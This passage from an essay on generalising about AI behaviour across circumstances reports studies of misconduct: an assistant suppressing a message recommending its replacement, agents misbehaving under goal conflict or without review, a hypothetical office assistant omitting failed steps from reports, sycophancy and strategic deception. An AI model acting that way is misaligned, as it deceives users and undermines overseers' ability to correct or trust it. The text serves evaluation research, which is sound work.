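0.348 / (5 − 4 × 0.348) ≈ 0.096, or about 0.10.

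Working forwards from there, a coefficient of 0.80 would require

(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.904 / 0.096) ≈ 38 instruments.

Even with unlimited runs, a single instrument would reach only about 0.12, because 87.6 per cent of the stable differences between models' preferences changed with the instrument. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument made no difference, to see how much of this could arise by chance. In those simulations, the same calculation gave 28 per cent on average and at most 44 per cent.

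The estimate of 38 assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as the existing five do. Two pairs of those five were closely related. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.99 between choosing and predicting a choice, and 0.86 between the two point-collecting tasks. But choosing had correlations of only 0.01 and −0.29 with the two point-collecting tasks. Thirty-eight variations on choosing between two outcomes would probably give very similar results, but that wouldn't show that the preference exists outside that kind of question.

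Differences between the models were much more consistent across the five instruments for some preferences than for others. The coefficient was 0.894 for how the models valued human oversight, but zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. The instruments therefore showed no stable difference between the models on those four outcomes, though the models may still have had preferences about them.

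These figures are rough. Hung carried out the study alone during a short research event, and the analysis included only five of the eight models because it required a score for every combination of model, outcome and instrument. Claude, Llama and Hermes (a model built on Llama) were missing too many scores. Claude refused 18 per cent of the questions, and whenever it gave a usable answer about trading one outcome for another, the rate was exactly zero. Hermes's answers often reached the length limit.

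Missing answers can distort a comparison, because their number also depends on the test. In Hung's study, 92 per cent of replies were usable when the cost was in words, but only 72 per cent when the model had to state a rate of exchange. In Shao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3.2 gave no usable answer to 45 per cent of the questions in English and 31 per cent in Chinese. A score that omits these questions covers only those the model gave usable answers to.

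### Changing the answer format and the scorer

Safety tests have similar problems. Besides the 60,112 evaluations in the main study of scaffolds, Gringras ran a smaller experiment that put 220 questions to five models, once with answer options and once without. These are the percentages of safe or correct answers:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
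| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Without the answer options, the safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher, while the score for general knowledge was lower. The ranking of the models also changed. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models. It resisted the user's opinion in 57 per cent of its answers, compared with 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. With open answers, Opus 4.6 came first with 75 per cent, and GPT-5.2 had 60 per cent.

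A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open answers. The gaps may therefore come from a change in the tested models' behaviour, from a lenient or strict judge, or from both.

Changing only the scorer can reverse a result. Gringras first detected refusals by searching for certain words and phrases, then scored the same replies with a language model. The two methods agreed only modestly, and four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated under the word search. An apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 under the language model. A second language model agreed with the first on about 95 per cent of a sample of the labels. This makes careless scoring less likely, but both models could make the same mistake.

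Scaffolds can unintentionally change the format. The one that splits up questions, for example, dropped the answer options. It also made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Without the scaffold, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49 per cent of cases and Llama 4 in 11 per cent. With it, they scored 32 and 30 per cent, so the difference between them fell from 38 points to 2.

To find out how much the missing answer options contributed, Gringras restored them in a smaller test on truthfulness and social bias. Opus 4.6 recovered 91 per cent of what it had lost under the scaffold and GPT-5.2 recovered 40 per cent, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop for some models, but they can't explain all of it. The extra text in the prompts may also have had an effect.

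### When the reliability is itself unknown

Gringras also asked whether a single safety score, averaged over the four benchmarks and four set-ups, would rank models reliably. The generalisability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is too wide to establish whether the score is reliable, because it includes values at which the score would be useless for ranking models and others at which it would be very good.

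The interval is so wide because only five models had complete results, which is too few to show how much models vary. If someone draws five values from a bell curve and measures each one exactly, the 95 per cent interval for the true variance still runs from about a third of the sample variance to eight times it. With 50 values, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the sample variance.

The estimate also changed a lot when Gringras varied the analysis. It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, was 0.37 under a method that could include a sixth model, and was zero with the data from before Gringras removed faulty records.

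If the interval had run from 0 to 0.1, a company could have given up on using the combined score to rank models. With the actual interval, the company has good reason not to base a release decision on the score, but it would need to test more models to find out whether the score works. Asking the same five models more questions would barely reduce the main uncertainty.

### Checking the office assistant

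The office assistant's testers don't use a questionnaire, but their counts of omitted failures could also reflect the test. They can check this in four steps:

1. **Reverse the items.** The testers made a step fail in every run, so an assistant that ended every report with "one of the steps failed" would have a perfect record. They should add runs in which every step succeeds. If the assistant reports a failure in those too, its 20 clean runs in circumstance 1 are evidence of a stock phrase and say little about its honesty.
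2. **Change the format.** They can ask for a paragraph in some runs and a checklist in others. If customers use both, a difference between them is a fact about the product, and the claim should mention it. If only the testers use checklists, results from checklists may not apply to customers at all.
3. **Change the scorer.** A program that searches reports for the word "failed" would count "the e-mail bounced" as an omission and accept "no steps failed" as an admission. Someone who doesn't know which circumstance a report came from should read a sample and compare their count with the program's. The testers should score both formats by both methods, so that they can tell the effect of the format from that of the scorer.
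4. **Keep what survives.** Before looking at the new results, the testers should decide how large a change would matter. With 20 runs, a fall from 12 omissions to 9 could easily be chance, so they may need more runs to detect a change of that size.

Sometimes the results support only part of a claim. Suppose the assistant always makes far more omissions in circumstance 10 than in circumstance 1, but its omission rate in circumstance 10 is 40 per cent with one combination of format and scorer and 75 per cent with another. The testers can still say that the assistant is much worse in circumstance 10, but if they give a rate, they should say which format and scorer produced it.

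## Narrowing the claim to particular circumstances

Particularisation means replacing a general claim about an agent with one restricted to stated circumstances. As part of this, the office assistant's testers still have to describe circumstance 10 in terms a user can recognise.

Many social psychologists regarded prejudice as an unfortunate but inevitable result of sorting people into categories. Michael Billig, himself a social psychologist, replied in a 1985 paper that people can also particularise, or mark a case as special. In a 1987 book, which *We, Unlike The Rest Of Nature, Stand As A Problem To Ourselves* (2009) quotes at length, he argued that the skills of categorising and particularising depend on each other. Any two things have endless similarities and differences, so whenever someone argues for putting them in one category, someone else can argue for keeping them apart.

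This freedom is easy to abuse. A manager who thinks Ben is rude can dismiss each of his kindnesses as a special case, and the assistant's supplier could do the same with the 12 omissions in circumstance 10. Each would then be keeping the general claim only by throwing out the evidence against it. An exception is informative if it comes with a rule for recognising more cases like it. "Ben is rude when someone interrupts him" puts some of his behaviour in a smaller category, and it implies that he will be rude if interrupted next week, which could turn out to be false.

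### Traits for narrow situations

The philosopher John Doris proposed replacing general traits such as courage with "local" ones, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. His chapter *Character and Consistency* begins with the everyday use of traits to explain and predict behaviour, as when we say that Peter didn't mingle at the party because he is shy, or that Brian will forget the meeting because he is absent-minded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, Doris and Gilbert Harman accepted that people behave consistently when the same situation recurs, but doubted that many people are honest or brave across different situations.

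Other philosophers have objected that traits this narrow explain very little. If a sailor stays calm in a storm with friends aboard, saying that he has the trait of staying calm in storms with friends aboard hardly explains why. These critics prefer to treat traits as inner inclinations, which can produce different behaviour in different situations. Suppose the sailor cares more about looking after other people than about his own safety. He might stay calm in the storm because his friends need him, but turn back at the first dark cloud when he sails alone. This one inclination would explain both acts, which Doris would need two local traits to describe.

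A local trait can still be useful for prediction. Someone choosing a crew for a winter race from the same group of friends may not need to know why the sailor stays calm. But the trait doesn't help predict how he would behave with strangers, or in a fire. Narrowing a claim is therefore worthwhile only if the narrow pattern is stable and the circumstances it covers occur often enough to matter.

### Stable patterns at a summer camp

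Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the best-known evidence that such patterns are stable. With Jack Wright, they had studied children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week residential summer camp, where observers unobtrusively followed each child for an average of 167 hours.

The researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. They asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, "so I will know him as well as you do", and noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features kept coming up: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or another child. From these the researchers chose five situations:

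- another child teases, provokes or threatens the child;
- an adult warns the child;
- an adult punishes the child with "time out" from the group's activity;
- another child makes a friendly approach;
- an adult praises the child.

For each situation, they converted a child's rate of a behaviour, such as verbal aggression, into a standardised score. A score of 0 is the average for that situation, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. This removes the effect of situations that make most children more aggressive. A child's five scores form a profile, which shows where the child is unusually aggressive or unusually mild.

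The researchers then divided each child's encounters into two sets and calculated a profile from each. If children differed only in their general level of aggression, the ups and downs in a profile would be noise, and the correlation between a child's two profiles would average zero. In generalisability theory, this is a test for a repeatable interaction between child and situation.

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult warned him, with an average score above 2, but less aggressive than most when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 showed nearly the reverse pattern. Compared with other children, he was most aggressive when someone approached him in a friendly way, and his profiles correlated at 0.49.

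These two children are only illustrations. A correlation between two sets of five numbers can easily be high by luck, and about one pair of random profiles in fifty would reach 0.89. The averages over all the children are stronger evidence:

| Behaviour | Average stability over all five situations | Average stability over the three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
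| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | Too rare to calculate | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All four averages for the five situations were higher than chance would explain. The averages for aggression and compliance were also higher than chance would explain across the three unpleasant situations alone. Some children were consistently worse when teased and others when warned, so they were not just reacting differently to pleasant and unpleasant treatment.

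Each correlation compares two profiles, each based on half of the observations. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a profile based on all the observations would have a reliability of about 0.64 for verbal aggression but only about 0.32 for friendly talk. After weeks of watching, a camp counsellor could reasonably rely on "he gets abusive when adults warn him", but should be much less confident about when a child will be kind.

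*Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* describes these if-then patterns as behavioural "signatures". Mischel and Shoda reanalysed Mischel and Peake's data on conscientiousness in college students. Students who thought of themselves as consistent had profiles with an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable. People may therefore see themselves as consistent because they repeat the same pattern of variation.

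### Describing a circumstance so that the claim carries further

Earlier studies of consistency had mostly defined situations as places and activities, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. The camp researchers could have done the same and reported that a child was aggressive during woodwork, but even a perfectly stable pattern of that kind would have been useless to a teacher whose school had no woodwork. Other children may tease the child during woodwork, at dinner or on the way to school. If teasing triggers his aggression, a claim about teasing covers all of those occasions and also explains why he behaves well in some woodwork sessions and badly in others.

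The features have to matter to the agent as well as to the observer. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers define situations by features that mean nothing to the people in them, the patterns they find will be unstable. In their theory, features of a situation activate a person's interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals, which produce the behaviour. If Child 28 took friendly approaches as mockery, that would explain his aggression and suggest that he might also react badly to compliments from classmates. This partly answers the objection to local traits, because a narrow pattern can help an observer identify the inclination behind it.

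The camp study supports this argument only in part. The observers recorded the same types of encounter at many places and times, but all within one camp and one summer, so the results don't show that the child who swore at counsellors also swore at his teachers.

### What changes a language model's choices

One way to define a language model's circumstances is by the kind of task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices that five models made between pairs of options. The models chose in five contexts: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or in response to the bare question. Before choosing, a model could reason in the given context for up to 768 tokens.

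In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers checked 300 pairs of contexts, each for one model and one question, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of them. They also tested smaller changes on Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the sampling temperature did so in 5 per cent. At the usual threshold, about 5 per cent of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect, while the change of context clearly did.

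In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in various regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to AI systems. Trhlik and colleagues gave each outcome a score, with "no change" fixed at zero, so that the scores predicted how often a model would prefer one outcome to another. The ratio of two scores is an exchange rate, so if preventing one death scores three times as high as receiving a sum of money, preventing the death is worth three such sums to the model.

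The broad order of the outcomes barely changed. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, and saving lives generally ranked above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate among the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, while the average ratio between two contexts was 1.55. For about one pair in twenty, the highest rate was more than 38 times the lowest, probably because ratios become unstable when one of the scores is close to zero.

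A general claim such as "this model values human life above money" therefore needs little narrowing, at least within these five contexts. A claim about how much money the model would trade for a life should specify the context. So should claims about some rankings that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three contexts.

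A tester cannot avoid the problem by asking the bare question either, because that is also a particular circumstance with its own results. All five models favoured countries in the Global North more in response to the bare question than on average across the contexts, and all five leaned towards the Global South when writing a video script.

But "video script" has the same weakness as "woodwork". A video script differs from a news article in tone, audience and use of the first person, and any of these could have changed the choices. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the context changed what a model preferred or only its guess about what the user wanted it to write. These explanations imply different choices in a wedding speech, which is informal and personal but isn't a video script.

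### Changing one feature at a time

Testers can separate such features by varying them independently. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute with 23 language models. They built 11 test environments in which a model could engage in "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acts of its own that go against norms or people's intentions. In one, an AI assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

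The researchers could change up to 12 factors in each environment. Six were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaving would serve the AI's goals. These included whether the AI had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether someone was planning to replace the AI and whether a human would review its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. The researchers set each factor randomly and independently, and collected 628,653 samples.

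They measured effects in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 33 to 50 per cent. For each model in each environment, their formula was

log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂,

where *b* is the starting level and each *c* is the effect of one factor at its current setting. Adding on the logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying the odds.

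The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act more or less independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92 per cent of the time. A claim about particular circumstances needs features like these, which worked in much the same way in a spam filter and in an office assistant. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding to prominent features of the story more than to consequences, though they note that they made this factor less conspicuous than the others.

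The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what all 12 factors explained, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most models. This share showed no clear trend with capability, although more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts.

Other features had different effects on different agents. More irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, and had almost no effect on Google's. A claim about the effect of irrelevant material therefore has to specify the family of models as well as the circumstance.

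Identifying a circumstance that changes an agent's behaviour doesn't establish why it does. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in a task where the user asked the AI to send an urgent e-mail opposing a purchase. These models practically always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The researchers counted asking as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but they think the models may have asked out of harmless caution.

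Järviniemi and colleagues' first environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. This kind of revision can bias comparisons between factors. If someone revises a test that includes a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour, the drop may occur only because the wording happened to suit the version with the threat. To reduce this risk, the researchers tried out their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes their comparisons more trustworthy, but they still selected the environments for producing misbehaviour, and the effects could be different in ordinary use.

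### Testing a suspected cause

The office assistant's testers look back over their results and notice that the user had stated a deadline in only two of the ten circumstances, 9 and 10. The assistant left out the failed step in 18 of the 40 runs with a deadline and in 2 of the 160 without one. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to luck within the runs.

But the testers could still have been lucky in finding a feature that fits. Ten circumstances can form 45 pairs. If a feature is present in two of the ten at random, it has a 1 in 45 chance of picking out exactly the worst two. The testers could easily think of 20 features, such as the length of the job, the user's tone, the type of file and the presence of an attachment. If each is present in two random circumstances, the probability that at least one of them matches the worst pair is

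1 − (44/45)²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So even if none of the 20 had any effect, the testers would find a perfect match more than a third of the time. Another thousand runs in the same ten circumstances would confirm that circumstances 9 and 10 are the worst, but wouldn't show that the deadline is the reason. The testers need a held-out test for that, which uses cases that played no part in forming the claim.

They also suspect a second feature matters. Circumstances 9 and 10 both had a deadline, but the assistant left out 6 failures in one and 12 in the other. The gap could be due to chance or to whether users can see the failure for themselves, for example because the bounced e-mail appears in their inbox. Before running anything, the testers write down both suspicions. They then create twelve new circumstances, three for each combination of the two features, and run each 20 times. They use similar kinds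 of job in all four groups, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from the work itself.

| | User cannot see the failure | User can see the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated deadline | 33 omissions in 60 runs | 2 in 60 |
| No deadline | 1 in 60 | 0 in 60 |

If only the deadline mattered, the testers would have expected about 27 omissions in each cell of the top row, based on the earlier rate of 45 per cent. They found 33 in one cell and 2 in the other. The deadline matters almost entirely when the user can't see the failure. A single odd circumstance can't account for all 33 omissions, because each circumstance had only 20 runs.

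The testers can now replace "the assistant is much worse in circumstance 10" with a claim that users can apply. If users state a deadline and can't see a failed step for themselves, the assistant leaves the failure out of its report about half the time. In the other three groups it did so in 3 of 180 runs. Treating the 60 runs behind the estimate of one half as independent gives a range of about 42 to 68 per cent, but the real uncertainty is larger because those runs come from only three circumstances.

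Whether the two features interact depends on the scale. A deadline raises the omission rate by 53 percentage points when the failure is hidden and by only 3 when it is visible. But on the odds scale, a formula with no interaction, like Järviniemi and colleagues', fits the counts almost perfectly. In that formula, a deadline multiplies the odds of an omission by about 74 and hiding the failure multiplies them by about 36. When neither feature is present, the formula predicts about one omission in 2,200 runs, and 60 runs without an omission are too few to distinguish that rate from zero. The testers should therefore give users the rate for each combination. "A deadline makes omissions 74 times as likely" would be badly wrong for a user whose risk is already high, and the multiplier is estimated from very few omissions.

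### How far to split

With two features, the testers have 60 runs for each combination. Ten features, each either present or absent, would give 1,024 combinations, so 240 runs would leave most of them untested.

Suppose the testers had run some new circumstance only twice, before they knew anything about deadlines, and had seen one omission. Its own record gives a rate of 50 per cent, which is a lot to conclude from two runs. The average over the original ten circumstances is 10 per cent, but using that figure would ignore the record altogether. Partial pooling combines the two, and gives the circumstance's own record more weight as its runs accumulate. For *K* omissions in *n* runs, the estimate is

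(*K* + αβ) / (*n* + α).

This is the formula for bags of marbles, with circumstances as the bags. β is the average rate, here 0.10, and the testers can estimate α as *W*/*B*, the variance within circumstances divided by the variance between them. Before rounding, this is 1.57 for the original ten, so the estimate is

(1 + 0.157) / (2 + 1.57) ≈ 0.32.

| Record in one circumstance | Rate from its own record | Rate with partial pooling |
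|---|---|---|
| No runs | None | 10% |
| 0 omissions in 2 runs | 0% | 4% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 12 in 20 | 60% | 56% |

Pooling changes estimates from two runs a great deal and those from 20 runs very little. It also avoids having to choose between one rate for everything and a separate rate for each circumstance. Pooling works for the effects of features too. When Järviniemi and colleagues analysed several models together, they gave each model and environment its own starting level but assumed that each factor had the same effect on all of them. Irrelevant material had opposite effects on Anthropic's and Meta's models, and that assumption hides the difference by averaging them. With partial pooling, each model could have its own effect, and the formula would pull that effect towards the average if there were few data.

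Once the testers know that a feature matters, they should pool each circumstance with others that share it. The eight original circumstances without a deadline had 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 omissions, which is no more variation than chance would produce. *B* for this group is therefore zero and α is infinite, so the formula gives every circumstance in the group the same rate of about 1 per cent. The testers have no evidence for splitting the group further, and a rule that treated the two circumstances with one omission as special would probably fail on new runs.

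But eight circumstances can't prove the whole group is uniform. If a new circumstance without a deadline produced an omission in its first two runs, the formula would still give a rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, two runs would contain an omission only about one time in fifty. The testers would do better to run that circumstance another 20 times than to accept the pooled figure, because something other than a deadline may be causing omissions there.

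## Revising the categories when exceptions accumulate

The office assistant's testers now know that it tends not to mention a failed step when the user has stated a deadline and can't see the failure. They don't yet know what kind of behaviour this is. A customer who lost a contract over a bounced e-mail might call the assistant dishonest. If the assistant then behaves honestly in a later test, the customer can either add another condition to the word or look for a better one. Category revision is the second option, and it means changing the classes of behaviour, circumstance or agent that the generalisation uses.

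Adding another condition is enough when the old category describes the behaviour well and only its frequency depends on the circumstances. A new category is worth trying when exceptions keep coming and each one needs an unrelated condition. Suppose a manager thinks a new clerk is lazy, but the clerk works hard on invoices, on anything for one particular client, and whenever a certain colleague is in the office. If invoices follow a template, the client sends detailed instructions and the colleague likes explaining things, "puts off work he doesn't know how to start" covers all three cases without exceptions. It also makes a new prediction, that the clerk will begin an unfamiliar job promptly if someone writes out the first step.

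### Any record fits some category

A category can fit every known case and still be useless for predicting new ones. Goodman's word "grue", whose meaning switches from green to blue at a certain date, fits every emerald so far as well as "green" does. A similar definition can remove the exceptions from any record. The assistant's supplier could define a "frank" report as one that either names the failed step or comes from one of the 20 runs in the original test where the assistant left it out. All 200 reports would then count as frank, but this wouldn't help predict whether the report from run 201 will name the failed step.

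A good revision correctly predicts held-out cases that the old category got wrong, and needs fewer special clauses than the old category would need to cover them. Adding a clause to the category "frank" for each of 20 exceptions doesn't help it predict anything new.

Counting clauses isn't enough by itself, because the count depends on the vocabulary. Goodman paired "grue" with "bleen", which covers blue things that someone examines before the date and green things that nobody examines before then. For a person who grew up with these two words, "green" needs the longer definition, because it means grue if someone examines the thing before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, which people have long used to make predictions. That is a sensible default, but it would favour "lazy" over any newly invented category.

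Testers can reduce the problem by choosing their categories before they see the exceptions, and by looking for a case where the rival categories predict different behaviour. The office assistant's 440 runs so far can't show whether "dishonest" or "leaves out bad news unless asked" describes it better, because nobody in those runs asked it about bad news.

### How people revise beliefs about groups

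People face a similar choice when they meet members of a group who don't fit their beliefs about it. *Cognitive Processes in the Revision of Stereotypic Beliefs* (Weber and Crocker, 1983) compared three accounts of what people do. The accounts differ in what they predict when the same amount of contrary evidence comes from a few very unusual members instead of many slightly unusual ones.

| Account | How the belief changes | Effect of concentrating the evidence in a few members |
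|---|---|---|
| Gradual adjustment ("bookkeeping") | Each piece of evidence shifts it a little | None |
| Sudden conversion | A few dramatic cases overturn it | More change |
| Subtyping | Unusual members go into a subgroup of their own | Less change |

Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, gives the example of a male golfer with a low opinion of women's golf. If he sees two women play superbly, he can classify them as "professional women golfers" and keep his low opinion of the rest.

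An earlier experiment had supported conversion. In 1977 Gurwitz and Dodge told people about three friends in a college sorority and asked them to predict what a fourth would be like. The predictions were less stereotyped when one of the three contradicted the stereotype in several ways than when the contradictions were spread over all three.

Weber and Crocker used larger samples, of 6 or 30 members of an occupation, and found the opposite: people's views became less stereotyped when the contrary evidence was spread over many members. When asked to sort the members into groups, people who had seen concentrated evidence typically made a single subgroup of the exceptions, while those who had seen dispersed evidence made between two and four subgroups. In another experiment, exceptions changed the stereotype more if they seemed otherwise typical of the occupation. Johnston and Hewstone (1992),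 in *Cognitive models of stereotype change*, also found that dispersed evidence changed stereotypes most, and that only the perceived typicality of the exceptions accounted for the change.

Brown suggests that sample size explains the conflict with Gurwitz and Dodge. One striking exception among three people is a third of the evidence, but a few exceptions among thirty are easy to set aside.

### How subtyping protects a bad generalisation

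Subgroups can be informative. *The Paradox of the Moderate Muslim Discourse* (2020) gives the example of dividing elderly people into "grandmotherly" and "elder statesman" types, which adds detail to a category too broad for one description. But people also make subgroups to dismiss evidence. In *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, Kunda and Oleson (1995) had people read about someone who contradicted a stereotype. Readers changed their view of the group unless they also learned a neutral fact about the person, which they then came to see as unusual for the group. Someone who thinks lawyers are outgoing, for example, might decide that a shy lawyer doesn't count because she works for a small firm. Neutral facts had no such effect when the person fitted the stereotype too well, which suggests that readers were explaining away a challenge to the stereotype.

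Putting exceptions in a subgroup does little harm if people still count the subgroup. In an example from Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, an observer knows of 30 group members, of whom 20 fit the stereotype and 10 don't. Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next member will fit it:

| What the observer does with the 10 exceptions | Calculation | Probability |
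|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 30 members together | 21/32 | 66% |
| Makes a subgroup and counts it | (2/3 × 21/22) + (1/3 × 1/12) | 66% |
| Makes a subgroup and ignores it | 21/22 | 95% |

Spicer and Sanborn argue that people usually count the subgroup. They showed 116 students descriptions of 90 lawyers in which two-thirds of the personality traits contradicted the stereotype. The students thought contrary traits were less common among lawyers when 60 of the lawyers had all of them, as subtyping predicts. The gap seemed to narrow as they read more descriptions, which would make sense if they were counting a growing subgroup, but this could have been chance. The researchers' mathematical model also provides only weak support, because its best-fitting version put every lawyer in a separate group and so predicted no gap.

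The office assistant's supplier would be ignoring a subgroup if it called the omissions "deadline behaviour" and went on advertising an honest assistant.

### Generalising from a few frightening cases

People can also adopt a generalisation on very little evidence. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does. They reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. She argues that people readily extend a property from a few cases to a whole kind if the property is striking, often because it is dangerous, and they think the other members are disposed to have it too.

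Treating all mosquitoes as disease carriers because some are is a reasonable precaution, since insect repellent is cheap and the disease can kill. But the same kind of generalisation can lead people to judge millions of others by the crimes of a few. They then rely on the belief that members of a group share an underlying nature, rather than on evidence about the rest of the group.

Such beliefs may also be hard to lose. Brown describes a 1986 study in which Rothbart and Park asked people how many acts it would take to confirm or disprove that someone had a given trait. The more unfavourable the trait, the fewer acts people thought they needed to confirm it and the more they needed to disprove it. A company may be right to withdraw a program after one disastrous act, because another could ruin the company. But it can make that decision because of how bad the act was, without believing that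 the program often behaves that way.

### Splitting and lumping in science

Scientists revise categories by splitting one or lumping several together. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that "jade" covered two minerals with different compositions, now called jadeite and nephrite. A mineralogist can't infer the density of one from the density of the other. In 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant showed that burning equal weights of diamond and charcoal produces the same amount of carbon dioxide, so both are carbon. Classing diamond and graphite together as carbon lets a chemist predict what they produce when they burn, but a jeweller who wants to know how hard they are still has to keep them apart.

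*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes double dissociation, in which either of two processes can fail while the other keeps working, as the best evidence that mental processes are distinct. For example, some people with brain damage can't recall events from their own lives but still know general facts, while others remember the events but lose the facts. This is a reason to divide memory into at least two kinds.

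### Whether sycophancy is one thing or several

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for a similar separation in language models. They distinguished sycophantic praise, such as calling the user brilliant, from sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5) although it can give the right answer. They compared both with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true.

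For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) over replies that showed the behaviour and over replies that didn't. Adding the difference between these averages to the activations makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes it rarer. If a single mechanism produced all three behaviours, changing one should change the others.

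Adjusting one behaviour mostly left the others unchanged. In Qwen3-30B, adjusting sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The separation was less clear for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points. Earlier researchers had successfully adjusted "sycophancy" as a whole, but a combined adjustment can affect several separate behaviours at once, so their success doesn't show that sycophancy is a single behaviour.

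The evidence from realistic conversations is more mixed. In one test, a user pressed a false belief over several turns. The adjustment for sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement adjustment. But the two adjustments had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes per conversation. Vennemeyer and colleagues had no realistic test designed to measure praise.

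Baez and colleagues then tried to divide sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion cases. In the factual cases, a model first corrected a user's false claim, then gave in when the user objected. In the opinion cases, it first took a neutral position, then endorsed the user's view. They trained probes to recognise one type of sycophancy and tested them on both. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks sycophantic replies above others, and 0.5 is chance.

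| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two types are therefore closely related inside Gemma but much more distinct inside Llama. In Llama, adjusting them separately cut opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent and factual sycophancy to 9 per cent, compared with 14 and 11 per cent for a single combined adjustment. Some of this gain may come from having two settings to tune instead of one. The probes may also have picked up accidental differences between the two sets of conversations, though Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and several other features.

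If the result holds, the right way to divide sycophancy depends on the model. Even if agreement and praise have separate mechanisms, the single term "sycophancy" may still help predict behaviour. Training that rewards pleasing the user could strengthen both, so that models high in one are usually high in the other. To find out whether this happens, testers must measure both behaviours in many models and circumstances.

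### Finding clear cases of deception

"Deception" covers an even wider range of behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the clear examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect can't help misleading predators by its shape. An opossum instinctively plays dead when threatened. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false.

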